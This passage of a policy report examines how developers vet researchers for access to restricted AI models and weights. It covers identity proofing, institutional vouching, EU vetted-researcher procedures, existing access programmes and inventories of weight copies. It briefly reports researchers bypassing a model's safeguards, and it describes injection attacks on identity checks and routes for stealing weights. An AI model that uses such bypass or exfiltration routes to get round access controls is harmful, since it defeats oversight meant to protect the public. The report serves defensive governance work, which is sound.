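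One superior document is enough for IAL2, which helps foreign researchers. An American service may have no access to a Ugandan population register, but it can check the signature on a Ugandan passport's chip with the issuing authority's public key.

NIST also limits error rates. Software that inspects photographs of documents may accept up to one in ten forgeries and reject up to one in ten genuine documents. Face comparison may wrongly match two people at most once in 10,000 attempts and fail to recognise the right person at most once in 100. If 500 honest researchers used a service that only just met these limits, the software would reject about 50 of their documents and then fail to recognise about five of the remaining 450 people. The developer therefore needs staff to deal with failed checks, even if it automates the rest.

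The newest requirements concern forged media. In an *injection attack*, someone feeds a fabricated picture or video into the connection between the camera and the checking software. NIST considers every kind of remote proofing vulnerable to some degree, including live video calls with staff. It requires providers to:

- look for signs that the video does not come from a real camera, such as virtual camera software or a device emulator;
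- analyse all submitted media for manipulation, and test the analysis software against known forgeries as well as genuine media;
- document how often the software misses a forgery, and share the figures on request with services that rely on it;
- train staff on video calls to notice delays, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone;
- give applicants on such calls random instructions, such as moving an object between the camera and their face.

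NIST says that capturing documents live and testing that a live person is present make forgery harder but cannot stop every attack. A developer that buys identity checks should ask the provider how often they miss attacks, because a certificate of compliance doesn't show this.

IAL2 with a face comparison seems a reasonable minimum for downloading the virus designer. IAL2 also allows a code sent by post, but NIST warns that family members and close associates can intercept it. IAL3 would suit level 4 models if a partner university could host the session. Otherwise, a researcher might have to travel abroad to show her passport in person.

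NIST's guidelines don't cover whether someone is entitled to a service, so even after an IAL3 check, the developer has to verify the requester's employment and project separately.

### Letting institutions vouch

The developer could also leave most of this work to institutions that already know the researchers. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose this for hosted biological AI tools and model their scheme on the rules that require banks to know their customers. It works as follows:

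1. The researcher applies to her own institution, which confirms her identity and role and decides whether the proposed use is legitimate.
2. The institution checks that she is not on a government exclusion list. The lists include people and organisations under US sanctions, designated terrorist groups and the Commerce Department's Entity List. The host also refuses anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.
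3. The host accepts the institution's word if the institution is on the host's own list of trusted ones. The host might consider whether the institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research funding and has complied with rules in the past, and it should demand more for riskier models.
4. If the researcher breaks the terms, she loses access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problematic users, or fails to deal with misconduct, may lose access for everyone. Hosts share a list of those they have excluded, so that a banned user cannot simply move to another host.

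Universities, government laboratories, non-profit institutes, hospital research centres and companies can vouch for researchers. They may also sponsor outsiders, such as visiting scholars and independent researchers. The sponsor submits the request, vets the person and the proposed use, and oversees the work, and any misuse counts against the sponsor.

Feldman and colleagues add two more layers, in which the host screens outputs and watches for behaviour that does not fit the declared purpose. They say the framework cannot control models that people run locally. If a developer used the scheme for weight downloads, both layers would be lost, leaving only the institution's judgement and the threat of penalties.

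The scheme therefore depends on whether institutions know whom to trust. Feldman and colleagues argue that institutions already vet researchers through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review. But a hiring committee mostly looks at ability, and an ethics board protects research subjects. A biosafety committee reviews laboratory work and may never hear of a project done entirely on a computer. Doctoral students were probably asked about their grades and research interests when they applied. An applicant's supervisor may know her well but also wants the project to go ahead, and the administrator who signs the form may never have met her.

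Their main precedent, the US Federal Select Agent Program, also only partly supports the premise. Under the program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins, institutions decide who may work with the material, but they rely partly on the Department of Justice's security risk assessments of individuals. Feldman and colleagues themselves suggest that the federal government might have to vet researchers who want the riskiest models.

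Institutions know facts such as whether a requester still works there, who supervises her and which project she belongs to. A developer can ask them to vouch for these facts and to report changes. Treating an institution's signature as evidence of the requester's good character would be unwise, at least until institutions have procedures for assessing character. The threat of penalties might lead them to create such procedures.

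When a developer penalizes institutions for misuse by researchers they vouch for, it should consider the rate of misuse and how the institution responded. Counting cases would punish large institutions for their size. If one in 1,000 of these researchers misuses a model each year, a university with 1,000 users would have about one case a year and an institute with 20 users would have about one every 50 years, even if both vet equally well. Penalizing a whole institution for one user's misuse also gives it a reason to keep quiet about cases. Treating prompt reports leniently would weaken that incentive.

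Shared exclusion lists make mistakes more harmful, because one host's error can shut a researcher out of every host that uses the list. Feldman and colleagues require a human review before a host suspends anyone, but leave appeals to each host. Hosts that share a list should at least record the reason for each entry and remove the entry if an appeal succeeds.

### Vetting by a public authority

In the European Union, public authorities vet researchers who want internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges these companies to share data with "vetted researchers" who study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. According to the European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026), ChatGPT has counted as a very large search engine since August 2026, so researchers should be able to request data about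 it too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules, gives many examples of data that researchers might request, but does not mention model weights among them. Even so, the procedure is the most developed public system for deciding who counts as a legitimate researcher.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator, lists seven conditions for access. Each researcher must be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, be able to protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and the data must be necessary and proportionate to the research.

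The evidence varies in strength. An applicant can show affiliation with an employment contract or proof of another legal association, but a signed declaration is enough to show independence. For funding, she gives the funder, the amount and the duration. To show that she can protect the data, she might supply a letter from her organisation confirming that it has suitable safeguards. Carter and Butchello's list has no equivalent of this last condition, and a developer that allows downloads would benefit from adding one.

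The procedure has several stages:

1. The lead researcher applies through an EU web portal, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one where the platform is established. A home regulator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, describes sending complete applications to Ireland, which then decides on the status of each named researcher.
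2. The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days from submission to send the platform a formal request for the data or tell the researcher why it cannot. It may take longer in justified cases.
3. The regulator decides how the platform must provide the data. It can insist on a secure environment with individual accounts and access logs, from which the researcher cannot remove the data.
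4. The platform may ask for changes. If it disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation, which it pays for and which may last up to 40 working days.

A researcher who is refused access receives reasons, but under the regulation only the platform can propose mediation. The regulator can also end access later if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

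The system has been slow so far. The detailed rules appeared in the EU's official journal in October 2025. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own application and advise other early applicants. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had been approved by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. By then, the standard 80 working days had passed for all 49.

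Part of the delay may arise because one office handles most of the work. *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025) put Ireland's share at 15 of the 25 designated services. Regulators also question applicants over several rounds, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. These problems might ease with practice, but a developer should not assume that a public authority could quickly vet hundreds of people for access to weights.

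One clear advantage of public vetting is that the company does not choose who examines it. For public data, though, Article 40 lets platforms handle applications themselves. X has rejected about three quarters of its applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters, according to another post on Bruns's Snurblog. The two companies may attract different applicants, but some platforms also demand information well beyond what the law requires.

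A developer could in principle accept "vetted researcher" as an attribute, though nobody held the status in mid-September. It would show that a regulator had examined a researcher's affiliation, funding and data protection for one project involving one platform, but not that the researcher needs a biological model or can be trusted with one.

### Researchers whom the checks disadvantage

The bias towards established institutions affects most of these checks. A new researcher has few publications and perhaps an empty ORCID profile. An independent researcher has no institution to confirm their claims. Someone in a poorer country may have an employer outside the login networks, no large grants and no passport with a chip. A developer that simply adds up points for evidence will reject many of these people, even though none of these gaps makes them more likely to misuse a model.

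Feldman and colleagues propose sponsorship as a remedy. It gives the developer an organisation to hold responsible, but the sponsor risks its own researchers' access for someone who may bring it little benefit. Many institutions will probably refuse people they do not know well. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal as a sign of risk, which seems unfair when it may only mean that the applicant has no contacts there. They also see little reason for people without an institution to use the most powerful biological tools on their own. That may be right for models that could help design a pandemic virus, but it is much less convincing for a level 2 model.

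A developer can also accept alternative evidence. Carter and Butchello's list allows "a reasonable explanation" when an applicant's publications or employer do not settle the matter. A conference organiser, a co-author or a funder might confirm facts in place of a university. For identity, NIST allows an *applicant reference*, a person who vouches for the applicant after passing an identity check at least as strong as the one required of the applicant. Alternative evidence should establish the same fact as the evidence it replaces. For example, a co-author can confirm that someone does research but may not know whether she still has her job.

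One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person to evaluate the evidence instead of relying on automated checks. NIST encourages providers to offer *trusted referees*, trained staff who can decide cases that the standard process cannot handle. People can understand an unusual career, but they may prefer institutions they have heard of. Written criteria and a recorded reason for each decision help. NIST's slides on the guidelines mention pass rates, completion times and response times for complaints as measures of an identity service's performance. A developer could compare these figures by country and type of institution to see whom its process keeps out.

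Appeals catch some of the remaining mistakes. NIST requires identity services to provide an easily found way to complain, and to assess whether it resolves problems. For access decisions, the developer should tell the applicant which condition she did not meet and have someone who took no part in the first decision review the case. The general message suggested earlier for automatic refusals is not enough here. A more specific one, such as "you need confirmation from an institution that we recognise", reveals little to a fraudster.

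To keep face recognition fair, NIST requires that error rates for any demographic group be no more than 25 per cent worse than the overall rate, taking sex, age and skin tone into account where they affect performance. If the software fails to recognise 1 per cent of people overall, it may fail to recognise at most 1.25 per cent of people in any group.

Each additional check also collects more personal data, and applicants with unusual backgrounds must provide the most. NIST limits identity services to collecting the information they need, and requires them to explain why they collect each item and obtain consent before using biometrics. They must also publish how long they keep biometric data and how they delete it. A developer can avoid holding passport images by using an outside service and storing only the result, date and method of the check. Project plans need protection too, because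 the developer may work in the same field as the applicant. An outside reviewer bound to confidentiality could read the plan and tell the developer only whether it justifies access.

### A borderline application

Suppose a molecular biologist in Kampala asks to download the virus designer, the level 3 model from the earlier examples. She works at a two-year-old non-profit institute with eleven employees. She wants to design gene therapy viruses for haemophilia patients whose antibodies block the viruses used in existing therapies. She needs the weights because her ethics approval forbids sending patient data abroad.

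On the first day, she returns a code sent to her institute's mailbox. The institute does not belong to a login network, so the developer records the university login as missing rather than failed. Because the institute is unfamiliar, an employee looks it up and finds its website and its entry in the national register of non-profit organisations. This satisfies the level 2 checks, so the developer gives her hosted access to the virus designer straight away.

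The download requires more. She has four publications, three of them from her doctorate at a Swedish university that is one of the developer's partners. When she logs in to ORCID, her profile shows that the university entered her degree and that she entered her present job herself. The signature on her passport's chip is valid, but the face comparison fails twice in poor light. A trained referee then compares her face with the passport portrait on a video call, asks her to move a hand in front of her face, and passes her.

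The employee calls the institute on the number in the national register. The director confirms the requester's job and describes the project correctly. But he founded the institute with her and is a co-author of her latest paper, so his word adds little to hers. The employee therefore contacts the foundation that funds the project, whose website lists the grant. A programme officer there confirms that the plan includes designing new viral vectors. Carter and Butchello ask for funding records only at level 4, but here the records make up for the weak confirmation from the institute.

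On day nine, she appears to meet every condition on Carter and Butchello's list for a level 3 download. The developer's own policy still denies the download because no partner university lists her as staff, a doctoral student or a visiting scholar. The developer tells her this in writing and explains how to appeal.

In her appeal, she argues that the rule excludes everyone at a new institute and that hosted access is useless for her patient data. A second reviewer agrees that nothing in the file counts against her but decides not to waive the rule. If she left the institute or its server were broken into, the developer would have to rely on her co-founder to report it and could not recall the weights. The reviewer suggests that she find a sponsor.

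Her former supervisor in Sweden agrees to join the project. His university gives her formal visiting status, names him as her sponsor and has its security staff review the server where she will keep the files. The developer's access committee approves the project for one year with both of them as members. She now meets the visitor rule, and a second person at the developer approves the download on day 38.

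If the university had declined, she would have kept her hosted access but could not have done the part of the project that uses patient data. Her full access depended on having studied at a partner university, and an equally careful colleague who had trained in Kampala might not have found a sponsor.

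## How existing access programmes decide

The biologist in Kampala needed 38 days and a sponsor to download the hypothetical model. To request AlphaFold 3, she would fill in a short web form and could expect an answer within the week.

AlphaFold 3's access programme and the gated repositories on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, release weights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for security professionals and academics give only hosted access, as did the restricted releases that the US government ordered or requested in 2026.

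### AlphaFold 3

Anyone may download AlphaFold 3's source code for non-commercial use, so Google controls access by restricting the weights. On Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, applicants enter their name and country, an organisational email address, a separate Google account for the download, and their organisation's name, country and website. If the organisation has no website, they can give another public page that confirms it exists, such as a LinkedIn page.

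The main condition is non-commercial status. Universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies qualify, but a university researcher working on behalf of a company does not. Google can look up the organisation, but only the applicant knows whether her project serves a company, so Google has to rely on her word for that. The first page of the form contains nothing about her project, her supervisor or the security of her computers, and she does not have to show an identity document.

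Google decides at its "sole discretion" and aims to reply in two to three business days. Approved users must not use the model commercially, share the weights outside their organisation, or train similar models on its output. Each file contains an identifier tied to the request, which could show whose copy leaked. Google may keep the record of the request and download for an extended period, even if the user deletes their Google account.

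These terms mostly protect a commercial interest. AlphaFold 3 is close to Carter and Butchello's example of their lowest risk level, at which they would not check anyone. The form is a reasonable way to enforce a licence, but a developer should not copy it for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### How university computing centres apply the terms

Many researchers run AlphaFold 3 on a cluster that their whole university shares. Boston University tells each user of its cluster to request, download and use a personal copy of the weights, rather than share a single stored copy, and says that the terms require this. Google's summary of the terms allows some sharing within an organisation. The second page of the form includes a question about centrally managed clusters, which Boston University tells its users to answer "No".

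Monash University's *AlphaFold 3*, a guide for users of its cluster, describes a similar arrangement. The computing centre supplies the software and reference data but leaves users to obtain the weights themselves, so that each user understands the legal limits. The guide also suggests that projects that may have commercial interests seek legal advice.

With personal copies, the computing centre does not have to decide who qualifies, and Google can link each file to one person. But a hundred users means a hundred copies of a one-gigabyte file in separate directories, and the security of each copy depends partly on its owner's settings.

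Some refusals have nothing to do with eligibility. Boston University warns that Google will reject staff who enter their university address as their Google account, because staff email runs on Outlook. Student addresses reportedly work because student email runs on Gmail. The university's support staff cannot intervene if Google refuses someone.

### Gated repositories on Hugging Face

Developers can use Hugging Face's request system instead of building their own. To do so, a developer marks the model's repository as *gated*. Visitors can still read the description, but to download the files they must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the developer. The developer can also ask them to accept terms and answer questions, for example about their affiliation or intended use.

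Hugging Face approves requests automatically by default, so the requester gets access as soon as she submits the form. With manual approval, she waits until someone at the developer accepts or rejects her request. In both cases Hugging Face grants access to individual users, and the developer can see who they are. Google uses automatic approval for MedGemma, its open models for medical text and images, so a user who logs in and accepts the terms can download the weights immediately.

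Automatic approval verifies almost nothing about the requester. Requesters can enter any affiliation, and anyone who expects to break the terms can open a new free account to do it. The developer gets a list of accounts and a record that each accepted the licence. This meets level 1 of Carter and Butchello's scheme but not level 2, where the developer also checks affiliation.

Manual approval can be much stricter, but Hugging Face provides only the queue of requests. The developer has to gather and judge the evidence itself, using the checks described in the previous section.

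### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Claude models block many requests about computer security, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes these blocks for approved users. The programme had a single level of access until October 2026. The version of 6 October has three tiers, which cover recent Sonnet, Opus and Mythos models.

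| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing the tools for this | The same for critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
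| Main evidence | Proof of identity or business registration; a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team | Also authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access still blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

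For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant. A testing firm needs only one of four things in its own name: authority to assign the public reference numbers for software flaws (CVE numbers), a recent credit for finding such a flaw, full membership of an international forum of security teams, or a testing accreditation. A smaller firm with none of these can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. The condition for firms is therefore:

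firm qualifies = N ∨ C ∨ F ∨ A ∨ (B ∧ P ∧ T ∧ W)

The first four letters stand for the single proofs (numbering authority, credit, forum and accreditation), and the last four for the smaller firm's registration, publicity, testers and recent work. A decision point could almost apply this as a rule, and it gives newcomers another way to establish the same fact. However, Anthropic adds that meeting the description does not guarantee approval.

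Anthropic prefers links its staff can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Google, however, accepts a LinkedIn page as proof that an organisation exists before sending out the AlphaFold 3 weights.

Academic status does little to help an applicant here. A university can apply as an organisation, but the evidence lists for Red Team Access cover only in-house security teams, testing firms and government teams. A university laboratory that studies how attacks work would have to present itself as one of these. A professor who applies alone can get only Defense Access, on the same terms as any other individual.

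Programs that use Claude usually identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who steals it. Defense Access limits keys to seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing them for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends that programs obtain short-lived credentials instead. The two higher tiers already require administrators to turn keys off in Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers. Organisations in these tiers must also attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, control their own devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and carry out background checks.

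The software can enforce some of these rules. In the Console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings comply. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, which counts every administrator as a user, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic relies on the organisation's statement for background checks.

By default, Anthropic keeps participants' data so that it can look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme internally without having its data kept. This matters to security teams whose queries describe unfixed vulnerabilities in their own systems, but each exemption removes some of the monitoring that justifies weaker checks for hosted use.

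An applicant who asks for a higher tier but so far qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to serve customers must apply again for each service, and the customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested repair cannot ask the model for an attack. This access is narrower than hosted queries, and it could suit biological models too. A hospital might receive a ranked list of candidate viruses for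 gene therapy without being able to query the model that designed them.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work, including tasks that the usual safeguards block, and Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of how often the company's models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with the usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

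At launch in August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, according to its programme overview, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few might hold Red access as an exception. One of the newest models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires approval on top of Red access.

OpenAI's published criteria are looser than Anthropic's. They include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A small testing firm can see which document on Anthropic's list it lacks, but it cannot check itself against "risk considerations" in the same way.

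For individuals, OpenAI is more exact about identity and login. Individual users must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports, and log in with a physical security key. When a user registers the key, the key sends signed information about its model, so OpenAI can refuse types it does not accept. In ABAC terms, this information is a device attribute issued by the key's manufacturer.

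OpenAI keeps checking these conditions after approval. A user who turns off the required account security, or removes her last suitable key, can lose access. Even if she restores the setting, she must verify her identity again and reapply.

The guide to troubleshooting Daybreak also reports that OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply under the current rules, without promising to readmit them. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In the OpenAI community forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant reported being refused after passing the identity check. Support replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals, but OpenAI now lets some applicants try again.

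Approved organisations may not pass access on to their customers. The programme's contract addendum also requires each organisation to cover what OpenAI owes third parties because of use that breaks the terms, and the usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. This gives organisations a strong reason to choose their users carefully, but it may also deter small firms that could not survive one large claim.

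OpenAI says on its application form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its vetting measures to prevent all misuse and that they work together with its other safeguards.

### Academic status as a condition for free accounts

OpenAI does use academic status in another programme, to decide who gets free accounts. In July 2026 it promised accounts to 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000 that summer. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, eligible institutions had to be recognised, degree-granting and highly active in research. This would exclude the institute in Kampala, whatever the quality of its work.

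According to the University of Oklahoma's letter to staff, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), applicants in August logged in with a university email address, confirmed their affiliation through the verification service SheerID, and supplied a preprint from the past three years that named them as an author. More than 13,000 people had applied, for up to 65,000 seats including collaborators. OpenAI decided to allocate the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. If all the applicants were eligible and wanted the full 65,000 seats, this would have met about 15 per cent of the demand.

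The terms have since become less generous. As of late November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers an approved researcher three ordinary Plus seats, down from five, for up to 12 months. Applicants must be research faculty or postdocs in one of seven fields, from biology to physics, with a related publication in the past three years. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes a smaller scheme that offers up to $1,000 of credit for research on responsible AI, using models that are already public.

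These checks ration a subsidy. If OpenAI wrongly approves someone, it loses the price of some subscriptions, and a lottery is a fair way to divide a scarce free good among qualified people. With dangerous weights, the loss from a wrong approval would not be limited to subscription revenue, and a lottery would not be a fair way to allocate access. A developer should therefore not treat approval for a free academic account as evidence that someone can be trusted with a restricted model.

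### The nationality directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that made nationality a condition of access to two models released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defence partners. The letter barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

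Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection may show where a customer is, but using location to infer nationality would misclassify both a Canadian in Boston and an American in Toronto. Because the directive made access depend on an attribute that Anthropic had not collected and nobody was ready to supply, the only safe decision was to deny access, as with the missing records in the worked policy.

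The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

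The legal basis was also new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the department had consistently held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Part of the letter relied on rules about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the restriction covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the restriction. The government was restricting remote access, which a developer can monitor and withdraw, while it had a policy of not enforcing an earlier rule that covered exports of model weights.

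On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. This replaced a test of each person's nationality with a list of organisations, which Anthropic could apply immediately. A foreign engineer at a listed company could now use the model, but an American at an unlisted one could not.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks.

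### The trusted-partner list

OpenAI came under similar pressure without a formal order. On 26 June it announced that, at the administration's request, it would release GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill on AI, objected that officials were choosing company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

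The extent of the government's control is in dispute. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of CNBC's report). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense if officials influenced the list of recipients without formally approving the release.

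Companies wanted to be on the list but did not know how to qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and reported confusion about how the programme worked. Daybreak, by contrast, has an application form.

In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan exempted lower-cost "open" models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right called for publication and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of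 the preview. In September, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked for a US review before Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the restrictions also reached an allied government's testers.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it. The nationality rule is gone, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are on general release. US officials still help choose users at the highest level, reviewing every application for Specialized Access with Anthropic.

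### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Asset | Attributes required | Evidence accepted | Who decides | Time | Duties after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Weights | Works for a non-commercial organisation | Organisational email, public web page, applicant's word | Google | Two to three business days | No commercial use; no sharing outside the organisation |
| Hugging Face, automatic | Weights | A registered account | Acceptance of the terms | Software | Immediate | The developer's licence |
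| Hugging Face, manual | Weights | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Developer | Set by the developer | The developer's licence |
| Cyber Verification Program | Hosted models with fewer cyber safeguards | Security work; for higher tiers, an established team | ID or business registration, public records, certificates, attestations | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Two days for the lowest tier; no target for the highest | Internal use, data retention, rules on keys and logins |
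| Daybreak | Hosted models with fewer cyber safeguards | Authorised defensive work | ID and hardware key for individuals; a separate review for organisations | OpenAI | No target | Internal use; liability for misuse |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Ordinary hosted accounts | Research faculty or postdoc in a listed field | Confirmed affiliation, recent publication | OpenAI, at first partly by lottery | No target | Academic use |
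| US trusted partners, June 2026 | Early hosted access | Unpublished | Unpublished | US government and the developers | Unpublished | Unpublished |

These programmes require stronger proof for hosted access than for downloads, because the hosted models can help break into computer systems, while the downloadable weights belong to models whose owners mainly want to enforce a licence. For the same model, hosted access ought to need weaker proof than a download, as explained earlier. None of these programmes strictly vets outsiders and then sends them dangerous weights. A developer that wants to release something like the virus designer could borrow Anthropic's lists of evidence and Google's marked files, but it would be the first of this group to rely on them for that purpose.

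All the programmes except automatic gating leave room for discretion. In the terms of the worked policy, permission requires both the written conditions and somebody's approval. This is reasonable, because a dishonest applicant could learn from a fully mechanical rule exactly which documents to collect, and no list covers every honest applicant. But written conditions limit what the person deciding can do without anyone noticing. If Anthropic refused a firm with a recent CVE credit, the firm could cite the published list and ask what else was wrong, whereas a company left off the trusted-partner list had nothing to cite.

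Discretionary decisions would be easier to accept if someone else could review them. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days and OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt, but neither describes an appeal to someone who was not involved in the first decision. Their descriptions also omit how many and what kinds of applicants they refuse, so outsiders cannot tell whether small firms and foreign applicants are refused more often.

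Access has become a competitive advantage, because a security company without the best models may lose customers to a competitor that has them. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for an earlier Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Two AI companies make most of the decisions about who gets access, and both sell security products themselves.

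Letting a government choose does not by itself solve this. The EU procedure for vetted researchers has public rules but is slow, while the US administration chose its trusted partners quickly and published no criteria. A public body could publish its conditions and still decide within weeks, but it would need enough staff to read the applications and a duty to explain its refusals.

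## Enforcing the decision on the weight files

When a company, committee or government approves a request, the storage system receives a short message, "permit". The enforcement point must turn this message into access to particular bytes. For a plain download, it looks up the file that the permit covers, creates a link that works only for this requester and expires after a few minutes, and tells the storage server to send the file. The permit should identify the file by its hash as well as its name. Otherwise, someone who can rename files could give a more dangerous model the approved model's name, and the system would release it on a valid permit.

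These controls protect only one copy of the weights. If an engineer has left another copy on a test server, anyone with an account on that server can take it without sending a request to the decision point. RAND warns that thieves can still steal the weights from an otherwise well-secured system if less secure copies exist. The developer therefore has to find its copies before it builds anything else.

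### An inventory of copies and routes

RAND's report considers five environments that hold weights, from training to installation at another organisation. The table adds backups and approved downloads.

| Copy | Why it exists | Who can reach it without using the download page |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Training saves the model at intervals in case it has to restart | People with accounts on the training cluster |
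| Research copies | Staff fine-tune, compress and examine the model | Users of shared folders, and of debugging tools that load all the weights |
| Internal deployment | Staff and their software agents use the model | Administrators of those machines |
| Servers for hosted access | Customers send queries | Anyone who can change the code that loads the weights |
| Installation at a partner | Another organisation runs the model itself | The partner's staff |
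| Backups | The developer may need to recover lost files | Anyone who can restore a backup |
| Approved downloads | The access policy permitted them | Anyone the recipient lets in |

For each copy of the weights, the developer can keep an inventory of the version, the location, the people who can read it, the person who approved it and the date for deleting it. It can then search its network for weight files missing from the inventory. A search by hash finds only exact duplicates, because compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the hash. These altered versions belong in the inventory too. RAND notes that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

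The second of RAND's five security levels lets researchers make extra copies of the weights, provided that the developer either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At the third level (SL3), designed to stop criminal groups and insiders, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places and employees cannot simply make another copy. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full duplication and the number of copies. The know-how behind a model is harder to control this way than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of it away.

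### Access for employees

Under the principle of least privilege, each employee gets only the access that their current work requires. Most work on a model does not require reading the weight file, since software can run tests and training jobs without showing the engineer the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), proposes limiting how many people can access the weights on their own by building interfaces for ordinary machine-learning work and then hardening them. The paper calls its whole approach exploratory, so this is an aim and does not show what Google does today. It also suggests treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, which would put software agents under access controls as well.

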